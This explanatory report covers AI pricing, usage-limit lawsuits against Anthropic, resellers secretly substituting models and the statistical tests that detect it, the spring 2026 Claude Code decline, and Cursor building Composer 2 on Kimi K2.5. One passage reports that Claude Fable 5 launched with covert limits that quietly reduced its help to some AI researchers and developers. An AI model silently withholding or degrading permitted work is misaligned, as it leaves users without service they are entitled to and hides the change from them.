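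The effort setting affected the number of tokens more than the choice between those two versions did. Raising Fable 5.1 from its lowest to its highest setting increased its output from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million and its score on the September index from 58 to 66. Lowering effort one step from the maximum saved $1.04 per task and reduced the score by one point. Many customers would save more by changing this setting than by switching to a provider with slightly lower prices.

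Costs per task can fall as well as rise. Artificial Analysis reported in November that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

Published costs per task protect customers only partly, because a customer's own work may look nothing like the tests. A business that spends heavily on AI can run the same few dozen typical jobs through several models and divide each model's bill by the number of acceptable results. An individual subscriber may not be billed for each job, and so may be unable to make this calculation.

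### Kahn v. Anthropic

Two subscribers are suing Anthropic in a federal court in California over how much usage their plans allowed. Until late October 2026, Anthropic sold individuals three paid plans: Pro for $17 to $20 a month, Max 5x for $100 and Max 20x for $200. On its sales pages, it invited customers to choose "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Karl Kahn, who had upgraded from Pro to Max 5x and then to Max 20x, sued in June 2026, and Solomon Smith has since joined him as a plaintiff. They want to represent other people who bought the Max plans.

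The dispute is about the difference between Anthropic's five-hour and weekly limits. Max subscribers received 5 or 20 times as much usage as Pro subscribers in each five-hour session, but their weekly limits were not 5 or 20 times as high. The weekly limit mattered more than the session limit to subscribers who used Claude every day rather than for one intensive afternoon. Kahn alleges that one full session on Max 20x consumed 15% of the week's allowance. At that rate, seven full sessions would exceed the weekly limit.

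The plaintiffs estimated the weekly difference by comparing emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it announced the weekly limits. According to Kahn's original complaint, *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the company told most Pro subscribers to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with its Sonnet 4 model in Claude Code. The figures were 140 to 280 hours for Max 5x, which is 3.5 times the Pro range, and 240 to 480 hours for Max 20x, which is 6 times the Pro range. Some of these totals exceed the 168 hours in a week because subscribers can run several copies at once. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so nobody could make the comparison from a single email.

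These multiples change which plan offers the best value. The table treats a Pro subscription, at $20 a month, as one unit of usage.

| Plan | Monthly price | Multiple in the advertising | Price per unit | Weekly multiple according to the plaintiffs | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | $20 | 3.5 | $28.57 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | $10 | 6 | $33.33 |

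According to the advertised multiples, a unit of usage costs half as much on Max 20x as on Max 5x, which matches the "Save 50%" label Anthropic placed next to the $200 plan. According to the plaintiffs' multiples, the $200 plan was the most expensive way to buy a unit of weekly usage. The emails promised 15 to 35 hours of the more powerful Opus 4 on Max 5x and 24 to 40 hours on Max 20x, so subscribers who paid twice as much were promised between 1.1 and 1.6 times as many hours.

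The estimates rely on broad ranges for "most" users, and according to the Pro email, usage would vary with factors such as the size of the software project. They also date from July 2025, and Anthropic may have changed the ratio between the plans since then.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*) and that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session. An asterisk on a main sales page led to a note that usage limits applied, and a help page gave further details. This defence does not depend on the weekly multiples being 5 and 20, so the dispute at this stage was mostly about what Anthropic had promised.

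Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, the plaintiffs have to show that a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test in an *Order on Motion to Dismiss* on 6 November 2026. Tse reasoned that customers pay for the plans by the month, so they could plausibly expect 5 or 20 times as much usage per month. The help page did not change this conclusion. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Tse's finding that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

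Smith can pursue a claim under the Act, and both plaintiffs can pursue claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the Act because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that the subscription was for personal rather than business use. Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits partway through billing periods. The plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend the dismissed claims, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). If they did not, Anthropic had until 16 December to respond to the existing complaint.

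This was a ruling on the pleadings, so Tse had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support a legal claim. Tse did not find that Anthropic had deceived anyone or that the figures of 3.5 and 6 were correct. Courts rarely dismiss claims of misleading advertising at this stage, so the decision is weak evidence of who would win at trial.

Anthropic has since renamed Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* promises five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week". Radar Digital reports that Ultra comes with ten times Pro's weekly usage and, for verified accounts, no five-hour limit. The prices haven't changed, so a unit of weekly usage now costs $20 on all three plans and the 50% saving is gone.

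According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), the renaming left the weekly allowances unchanged. If so, the $200 plan already provided ten times Pro's weekly usage when Anthropic still called it Max 20x. That is more than the plaintiffs estimated for 2025, but half of what a customer would have expected if they read "20x" as a weekly or monthly multiple. The new wording does not settle the case, which concerns the earlier advertising, but it shows that a provider can state the period in a few words.

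Users of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, have also complained about weekly limits. In a Google developer forum thread, *Why is "No weekly rate limit" no longer true?*, a subscriber to the Ultra plan reported waiting two days for an allowance that was supposed to refresh every five hours. Another user wrote that Google had changed the plan's description from "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits". Customers could not tell from either description how much work they could do in a week. A forum thread is weak evidence of how many customers the change affected.

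When an allowance is vague, a provider that is short of computing capacity can tighten limits without announcing a price rise, and one with spare capacity can loosen them. According to Kahn's complaint, individual subscribers can see only what percentage of their weekly limit they have used. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* reports that Anthropic's enterprise plans, by contrast, include spending caps and detailed usage figures.

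### From allowances to meters

Those business customers are being moved from flat prices to metered ones. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would replace its flat fee per user with a smaller fee plus a charge for every token they use. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* gives the old fee as $40 a month for a standard user and $200 for a premium user. The new fee is $10 a month for non-technical staff and $20 for those who use Claude Code. Forrester adds that customers lost the 10% to 15% discounts they had typically received on tokens.

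Agents are the main reason for the move away from flat fees. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* explains that a person might send dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, whereas an agent can generate thousands. Flat fees worked only if most users consumed a small part of what their subscriptions allowed. Anthropic also began to meter individual subscribers' use of outside agent tools separately, and gives them a monthly credit to spend on those tools. According to Forrester, OpenAI and Google are moving in the same direction, and Google measures use of Gemini by the computing power it requires.

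Metering shifts the risk of heavy use from Anthropic to the customer. A company with 100 developers might have ninety who each use $50 worth of tokens a month and ten who run agents all day and use $2,000 worth each. With premium subscriptions for everyone, the company would have paid $20,000 a month if they all stayed within the plan's limits. With metering, it pays $2,000 for access and $24,500 for tokens, or $26,500 in total. If the ten heavy users double their consumption, the bill rises to $46,500. Under the flat fee, Anthropic would have borne any extra cost within the limits. But a company whose developers all resembled the ninety light users would pay only $7,000 with metering.

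There is a good argument for charging customers for what they use. Under a flat fee, a developer has little reason to stop an agent that is making no progress, which is a moral hazard on the customer's side. Light users also help to pay for heavy ones. Customers choose how many agents to run and for how long, so charging per token encourages them to run agents only when the results are worth the cost.

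But customers do not fully control how many tokens they use. The provider chooses the tokenizer, trains the model to reason at greater or lesser length, and sets the default level of effort. Metering makes the customer pay for those choices. The provider can also handle chance variation in the cost of individual tasks more easily, because it can average them over many customers. A small business with a handful of large jobs cannot average out one that costs 19 times the usual amount.

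Large companies have also struggled to predict their consumption. Axios, citing The Information, reports that ServiceNow and Uber had already used up their AI token budgets for the year. Forrester advises customers to ask for the assumptions behind any usage forecast before they commit to a level of spending, because the forecast now matters more than the price per user. It also suggests measuring the commitment over a full year and agreeing in advance what extra usage will cost.

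A customer who pays a fixed price for extra tokens may still need more of them than planned. Suppose a company set a 12-month budget based on its use of Opus 4.6, then switched to Opus 4.7 at the start of the year. With the average increase Jellyfish measured, the company would run out of money in a little over ten months, despite doing the same work at the same price per token.

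## How can a customer know which model answered?

A provider's reply usually names a model, but the provider's own software fills in that name, so a customer who wants independent evidence has to look for it in the text of the reply. Researchers have developed tests that do this, and some of these tests have revealed mismatches at unofficial resellers. The tests work well when a seller replaces every answer with one from a very different model, but badly when it replaces only a few answers or uses a slightly reduced copy of the right model. They also can't rule out changes to the settings and instructions around the right model. Such changes made Anthropic's Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026.

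### What a seller saves by switching models

The cheapest form of model substitution is to answer with a smaller model. A provider can also use an older release, or a copy of the advertised model with reduced numerical precision. A model consists of billions of numbers, which providers often store in 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 bits, known as quantisation, shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 70, so it needs less hardware and often runs faster. A provider may also switch models because the requested one is overloaded, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, but the customer still doesn't get the model they paid for.

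A reseller can greatly increase its profit by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's price for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a reseller adds 5% to that price and handles a million requests a month, each with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. It pays OpenAI $11,250, collects $11,812.50 and keeps $562.50. If it sends 10% of the requests to a small open-weight model that costs 10 cents per million tokens to run, it saves $1,125 in fees to OpenAI and spends $20 on the substitute. Its profit almost triples, to $1,667.50.

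Replacing the model on every request would earn the reseller far more than replacing it on a few, but customers would find out sooner. Suppose GPT-5 gets 90% of a customer's tasks right and the substitute gets 70%. A single wrong answer doesn't prove substitution, because good models also make mistakes. If the reseller replaces every answer, a customer who tests about 25 questions has an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest seller. If it replaces one answer in ten, accuracy falls only to 88%, and the customer needs about 1,500 questions for the same chance of detecting it.

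### An audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without disclosing how they obtain it. An API is the connection through which one company's software uses another's. Many of these services' customers live in countries where the models' developers don't sell access.

To find the services, the researchers searched the code behind papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used models through an API, 21 relied on at least one unofficial service. The researchers then looked for the same web addresses in other public code and repeated the search until no new services turned up. They found 17 services, which 187 academic papers had used. The list leaves out marketplaces such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15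 of the 17, and four have since closed.

The researchers audited three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. On each service they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). They asked the official versions the same questions and ran each test three times.

On mathematics and science, average accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below the official level at the best service and 9.8 points below at the worst. On medical and legal questions, all three services fell short by about 15 to 17 points. Most of that shortfall came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's official version answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly.

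To check which model each endpoint was running, the researchers used the fingerprinting program LLMmap. It sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers and finds the known model whose answers produce the most similar list. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official version did.

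So many failures are unlikely to be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues tested the program on six endpoints of their own, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

The program's guesses about which model was answering deserve less trust. It matched GPT-5 at two services to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model with 9 billion parameters would be unlikely to come so close. In four of the 11 mismatches, the program's guess was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The fingerprints are therefore better evidence that an endpoint differed from the official service than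 of how it differed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that lost the most accuracy, passed the identity check at all three services. The researchers suggest the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. The three services also scored almost the same, which might mean they shared a supplier, though the audit could not establish the cause.

Paying more didn't seem to help. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet its endpoint failed the identity check. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, although the sample is too small to rule one out. They did not contact the resellers and do not claim to have shown intent. Their results also cover only three of the 17 services and provide little evidence about official providers or established marketplaces.

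### Recognising a model from its text

Cai and colleagues frame the problem as a comparison between two probability distributions. For any prompt, the advertised model has some probability of producing each possible answer. A service is honest if its own answers follow those same probabilities for every prompt a customer might send. The auditor can't observe the probabilities of the service directly, but can collect its answers, collect others from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. If the provider sends a share *ρ* of requests to a substitute, the customer receives a mixture:

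*answers received = (1 − ρ) × advertised model + ρ × substitute*

As *ρ* shrinks, the mixture approaches the honest service and the auditor needs more answers to tell them apart.

Cai and colleagues tried several tests and found ways around each. Earlier work had trained programs to tell different models apart by their style with about 98% accuracy, and to tell larger from smaller models in one family with about 80% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, it did no better than guessing.

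Asking a model its name doesn't work if the provider has added a hidden instruction to give another one. Tests with known answers are also unreliable for detecting quantisation. A quantised copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original. A customer might reasonably accept such a small loss, but smaller models can lose more. Quantisation lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.2%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

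Another method, model equality testing, compares whole samples of answers. It could detect when a service used a quantised copy of a large model to answer every request. But when the copy answered only 20% of requests, the test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one.

Token probabilities give an auditor a stronger signal than text, but providers can withhold them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model to generate probabilities for comparison. Secure hardware could attest to which model ran, if providers agreed to use it.

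An audit also has to avoid accusing honest providers, who may run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or standing instructions. Even identical settings don't guarantee identical text. Cai and colleagues set two open-weight models to choose the most likely token at every step, which should in theory make every copy produce the same text. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

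### API-TAIL: looking for answers that stand out

A provider's legitimate settings tend to shift all of its answers together, whereas occasionally substituting another model leaves a few answers that look out of place. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this difference. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and then works through three steps.

The auditor begins by running a trusted copy of the advertised model over each answer, to see how probable the copy finds every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. Each answer gets a score:

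*z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation*

An answer with a total surprisal of 60 has a score of 3.75 if the model's own answers would average 45 with a standard deviation of 4.

Next, the auditor corrects for the provider's settings. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all its scores will be high. The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures and keeps the temperature at which they add up to almost zero.

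Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. Some honest answers also score that high, so the auditor needs a threshold. To set it, the auditor generates answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and, for each combination, finds the count that honest audits exceed only 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts. For answers of ordinary length from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, it was five, so the audit would flag a provider with six such answers out of 200.

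The researchers collected 143,955 responses from commercial services. They tested for false alarms on 26 endpoints that sold Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter and whose documentation suggested they were honest. The test flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The researchers then simulated dishonest providers by mixing real answers from cheaper models with answers from the advertised model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to catch a seller of Qwen3.8-27B that replaced one answer in ten.

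| Substitute | Caught on short answers | Caught on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, run by another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Another developer's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test is weakest at detecting the previous release, the substitute most like the advertised model. When that release ran on the developer's own platform, the test detected no more than 7% of cases with ordinary answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. It also missed copies reduced to 4 bits when answers were short. With longer answers, it never flagged the 4-bit copies of Qwen, and it flagged those of Gemma in 2% to about half of audits.

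The test can raise false alarms if the auditor overlooks a legitimate setting. For example, the developer of Qwen applies a penalty that discourages repetition. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short answers. Another provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. An alarm means that the answers don't fit any configuration the auditor allowed for, so the provider should have a chance to explain.

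An audit takes a few minutes of computing and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. But the auditor needs the advertised model's parameters, so customers can't use API-TAIL to check Claude or GPT models. The study offers some reassurance about the market for open-weight models. Nobody had confirmed that the 26 endpoints were honest, but any that regularly used a very different model would probably have triggered a high rate of alarms.

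### IRIS: asking for random numbers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents *IRIS*, a test that does not need the model's parameters. The auditor only has to buy answers from a trusted source, such as the developer, so the test can also be used on proprietary models.

One auditing method relies on the fact that language models are poor at producing random numbers. Asked repeatedly for a random digit, one model might favour 7 and another 4. The auditor collects random strings from the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and describes each string with 179 measurements, such as how often symbols repeat. The auditor then uses these measurements to train a program to estimate which model wrote a string. To check whether a service has replaced the model entirely, the auditor averages the evidence over several answers.

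Partial replacement needs a different statistic. The auditor sets a cutoff that the advertised model's answers rarely cross and counts the service's answers that do, which the researchers call tells. The count also gives an estimate of how many requests the provider diverted:

*share diverted = (observed tell rate − honest tell rate) ÷ (substitute's tell rate − honest tell rate)*

If 2% of the real model's answers are tells, 62% of the substitute's are, and the auditor observes 20%, then the substitute's estimated share of the answers is (20 − 2) ÷ (62 − 2), or 30%. A customer could use this estimate to argue for a partial refund, whereas API-TAIL only indicates whether to raise an alarm.

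The number of requests needed to detect a substitute model depends on how distinctive its output is. If it often produces strings that the advertised model almost never does, halving the share of requests diverted to it roughly doubles the number needed. If the two models write similar strings, halving that share quadruples the number. Substitution is therefore hardest to detect when a seller uses a close relative of the advertised model and diverts few requests to it.

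The researchers simulated diversion using real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, which gave 272 pairs of an advertised model and a substitute. Only 218 pairs were distinct enough to test. The other 54 included close relatives within the Qwen and GPT-4 families, which are among the most likely substitutes. With 80 requests and 30% of answers replaced, the test detected diversion in an average of 85% of cases across the 218 pairs, and it flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. Detection fell to 78% when the real substitute was missing from the auditor's collection.

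IRIS can also detect differences that aren't caused by a change of model. When the researchers compared providers of the same open-weight model, the test could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, because the providers used different precision or software. A customer would have to rule out such differences before accusing a provider of substitution. Few customers ask for strings of random digits, so a provider could also try to recognise the test's requests and answer them with the genuine model. API-TAIL's ordinary prompts are harder to single out. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work showing that a seller can train a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

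IRIS is designed to ignore changes in reasoning effort, on the grounds that a gateway billing by the token makes no extra profit from them. That argument doesn't hold for subscriptions, where less reasoning saves the provider money.

### When the service changes but the name does not

Providers also switch models openly. Anthropic's safety filters divert flagged queries from its Fable models to another model, which for Fable 5 was Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports the effect on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of tasks. IRIS looks for the same kind of mixture, but Anthropic tells customers about this one and gives safety as the reason.

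Anthropic was less open about another set of safeguards. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with limits that reduced its capabilities for some AI researchers and developers without alerting them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic had made the safeguards visible by 11 June, according to an update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). The episode shows that a well-known provider deliberately reduced what a named model would do without telling the user at the time, though it isn't evidence of cost-cutting.

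### The decline of Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. The best-known complaint was an analysis that appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Its main finding, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), was that Claude had gone from reading several files before editing code to making changes with less context. Laurenzo linked this to a drop in reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning had made it hard for customers to check the quality of the work as well as the bill.

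Anthropic at first defended itself by saying it had announced its changes in a public changelog, according to Fortune (2026). On 23 April it published a fuller account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its stated purpose | What went wrong | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default effort from high to medium | Shorter waits; the program could seem frozen | Users found the answers less intelligent | 7 April |
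| 26 March | Deleted old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to keep its messages short | Less wordy answers | Scores fell 3% on one coding evaluation | 20 April |

The bug made Claude lose track of why it was doing things, which made its work worse. The bug also stopped caching from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some subscribers used up their allowances faster than expected.

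Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were grounded in real problems, caused by the software and instructions around the models, not the models themselves. A customer could have correctly confirmed that Opus 4.6 was answering and still received worse service than in February.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude on purpose to save computing power. The suspicion was plausible because Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened limits at busy times. All three changes also tended to reduce the amount of text the model processed or wrote, which saves a provider money on subscriptions. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied the lower effort setting was related to a shortage of computing power.

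The bug was almost certainly an accident, since it broke caching, which raised the company's own costs as well as annoying its customers. The company deliberately added the instruction to write briefly but did not intend to reduce quality, since weeks of internal testing had shown no loss.

Lowering the default effort is the hardest to classify. Anthropic knew when it made the change that medium effort scored slightly lower in its own tests. It told users through a notice in the program, but many said they had missed it. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app could not change it. Anthropic said that high effort caused long waits and used up allowances, which is plausible, and saving computing power could have been a further reason.

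The timing suggests that a shortage was not the whole explanation. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and later set an even higher default for Opus 4.7. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the SpaceX deal came only in May, when Anthropic also raised the five-hour limits and removed the reduction at peak hours. The shortage evidently affected how much subscribers could use Claude, but there is no direct evidence that it affected how well Claude worked.

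### Full fees for a degraded service

Isabelo Pascual has sued Anthropic in the Northern District of California, the same federal district as the Kahn case, for charging subscribers the full price during this period. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), the complaint objects to the Claude Code faults and to a change on 26 March that used up five-hour limits faster during weekday peak hours. Anthropic introduced the bug the same day, so a subscriber whose allowance ran out early could not have known whether the deliberate change or the bug was the cause.

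The proposed class covers people who subscribed directly between 4 March and 6 May, the day Anthropic raised the limits and dropped the peak-hour rule. Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits on 23 April, but the complaint says it refunded nobody. A reset is worth at most about a week's allowance, or $46 on the $200 plan, and the period in the complaint lasts nine weeks. Some subscribers lost much less than that, because the faults affected different users at different times and those who rarely used Claude Code may not have noticed.

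As reported, the complaint doesn't require proof that Anthropic deliberately weakened Claude. Kahn's case is about how much usage Anthropic promised, while Pascual's is about whether the service was worth the price. Anthropic's account supports many of the facts but doesn't settle whether a monthly fee entitled subscribers to a particular quality. These are allegations, and Anthropic may have defences that the report doesn't mention.

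### How well did reputation work?

Anthropic had a lot to lose. It had built its brand on being more open than its competitors and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers had recently shown they would switch providers when many moved from ChatGPT to Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Nolan thought the backlash could derail the company's growth.

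The pressure led Anthropic to reverse the effort setting after 34 days and publish its account after 50. It promised to test changes to the model's instructions more thoroughly and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. It also credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. This was a fairly strong response to a problem that had no effect on customers' invoices.

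But it took weeks of complaints from expert users who ran the product all day and compared results in public. Even Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, and it had trouble telling the reports apart from normal variation in feedback. A small business that used Claude to summarise contracts would have been unlikely to notice a similar decline, and a provider that replaced 5% of its answers might never face such a backlash. Customers also suspected all three changes alike, because they had no way to tell a bug from a cost-saving measure.

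Reputation protects customers even less from the resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited. Those customers often had no official alternative, and most of the resellers had no identifiable owner. An operator caught substituting models could close the site and open another under a new name.

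## Must a seller say whose model is inside its product?

A seller can always provide the model it advertised without telling customers who made it. This differs from secretly replacing a named model, because customers get the product they ordered. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and sell the result under a new name. The law rarely requires the seller to tell the final customer where the model came from. The best-known case is Composer 2, a model that the programming tool Cursor released in March 2026.

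### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March. The announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credited its improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run". The model cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the bulk training that first taught it language and code, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an existing model. The announcement did not say that this was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

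A developer known as Fynn identified the model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each outgoing request and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery instead.

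Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership", so the complaint against Cursor is about disclosure rather than unauthorized use.

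Cursor soon published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains why Cursor chose it. Rush thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post introducing the report. When Composer 2.5 came out in May, handyai (2026) could report in *Model Drop* the same day that it also used Kimi K2.5.

### What silence can be worth

One possible gain from not naming the model is a higher price. Suppose several companies host an open-weight model for $3 per million output tokens, and a comparable proprietary model costs $15. A seller that puts its own name on the open-weight model might charge $10, because customers would compare it with the proprietary one. If they knew which model it was, they would compare it with the $3 service and pay extra only for what the seller had added. Customers who know the model's name can easily compare prices.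 When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling it on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

Composer 2 is not a clear example of this. Its standard version cost a tenth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor made a faster version the default at three times the standard price, but that was still only three-tenths of the price of Opus.

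Cursor had more to gain with investors. It was valued at $29.3 billion and was discussing a new funding round at about $50 billion. When Composer 2 launched, Constellation Research described it as the result of Cursor's decision to build its own coding models. The Decoder thinks Cursor most likely kept quiet because naming Kimi would have meant conceding that Cursor could not build a leading model from scratch, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. VentureBeat draws a similar conclusion. Both infer the motive from the circumstances, and whoever wrote the launch post may instead have left Kimi out by mistake.

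The disclosure does not seem to have hurt Cursor much. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April, a month after the base model's identity became public, SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. The Decoder argues that Cursor could have advertised the base model as proof that a small team can match far more expensive models by training an open one.

A seller that doesn't name the model in its product can also avoid customers' rules on security and country of origin. Some government and corporate buyers avoid Chinese technology, but a purchasing department can't apply such a rule to a model it doesn't know about. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) described how companies can adapt and rename a model and put it in other products without disclosing its origin. The committees used Anysphere,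 Airbnb and DoorDash as case studies.

Even investigators have difficulty tracing such models, because free downloads leave no payment record. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer. But DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees' chairmen are campaigning for American alternatives, so their account of the dangers deserves some caution, but these figures come from the companies.

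Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

### Is it still the same model?

Cursor's best defence is that its model differed materially from Kimi. Robinson's figure implies that Cursor's own training used three times as much computing power as Moonshot's. The technical report also compares the two models on three sets of programming tasks. For the two public sets, it gives Moonshot's own results for Kimi alongside those from Cursor's tests.

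| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The improvement on CursorBench is large, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 for the same kind of task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 leads Kimi by 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whose score for Kimi one uses. The gain on Terminal-Bench is substantial either way. Customers who used Composer 2 inside Cursor probably got a noticeably better programming model than plain Kimi.

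The share of computing power is a weaker measure of how much each company contributed. Composer 2 kept the size and design of Moonshot's Kimi, with 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor picked Kimi after testing how well candidate models already knew code. Some of what customers were paying for therefore came from Moonshot.

The extra training is a good reason for Cursor to sell the model under its own brand and charge for the improvement. It is a weaker reason not to name the base model, since Cursor could have named Kimi and published the same comparison.

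### What a buyer learns from the base model

A customer who doesn't know which base model a product uses can't plan for the seller having to replace that model or raise its price. The seller may have to do either if the model's licence limits commercial use, the next version comes with stricter terms, or a government bans the model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately.

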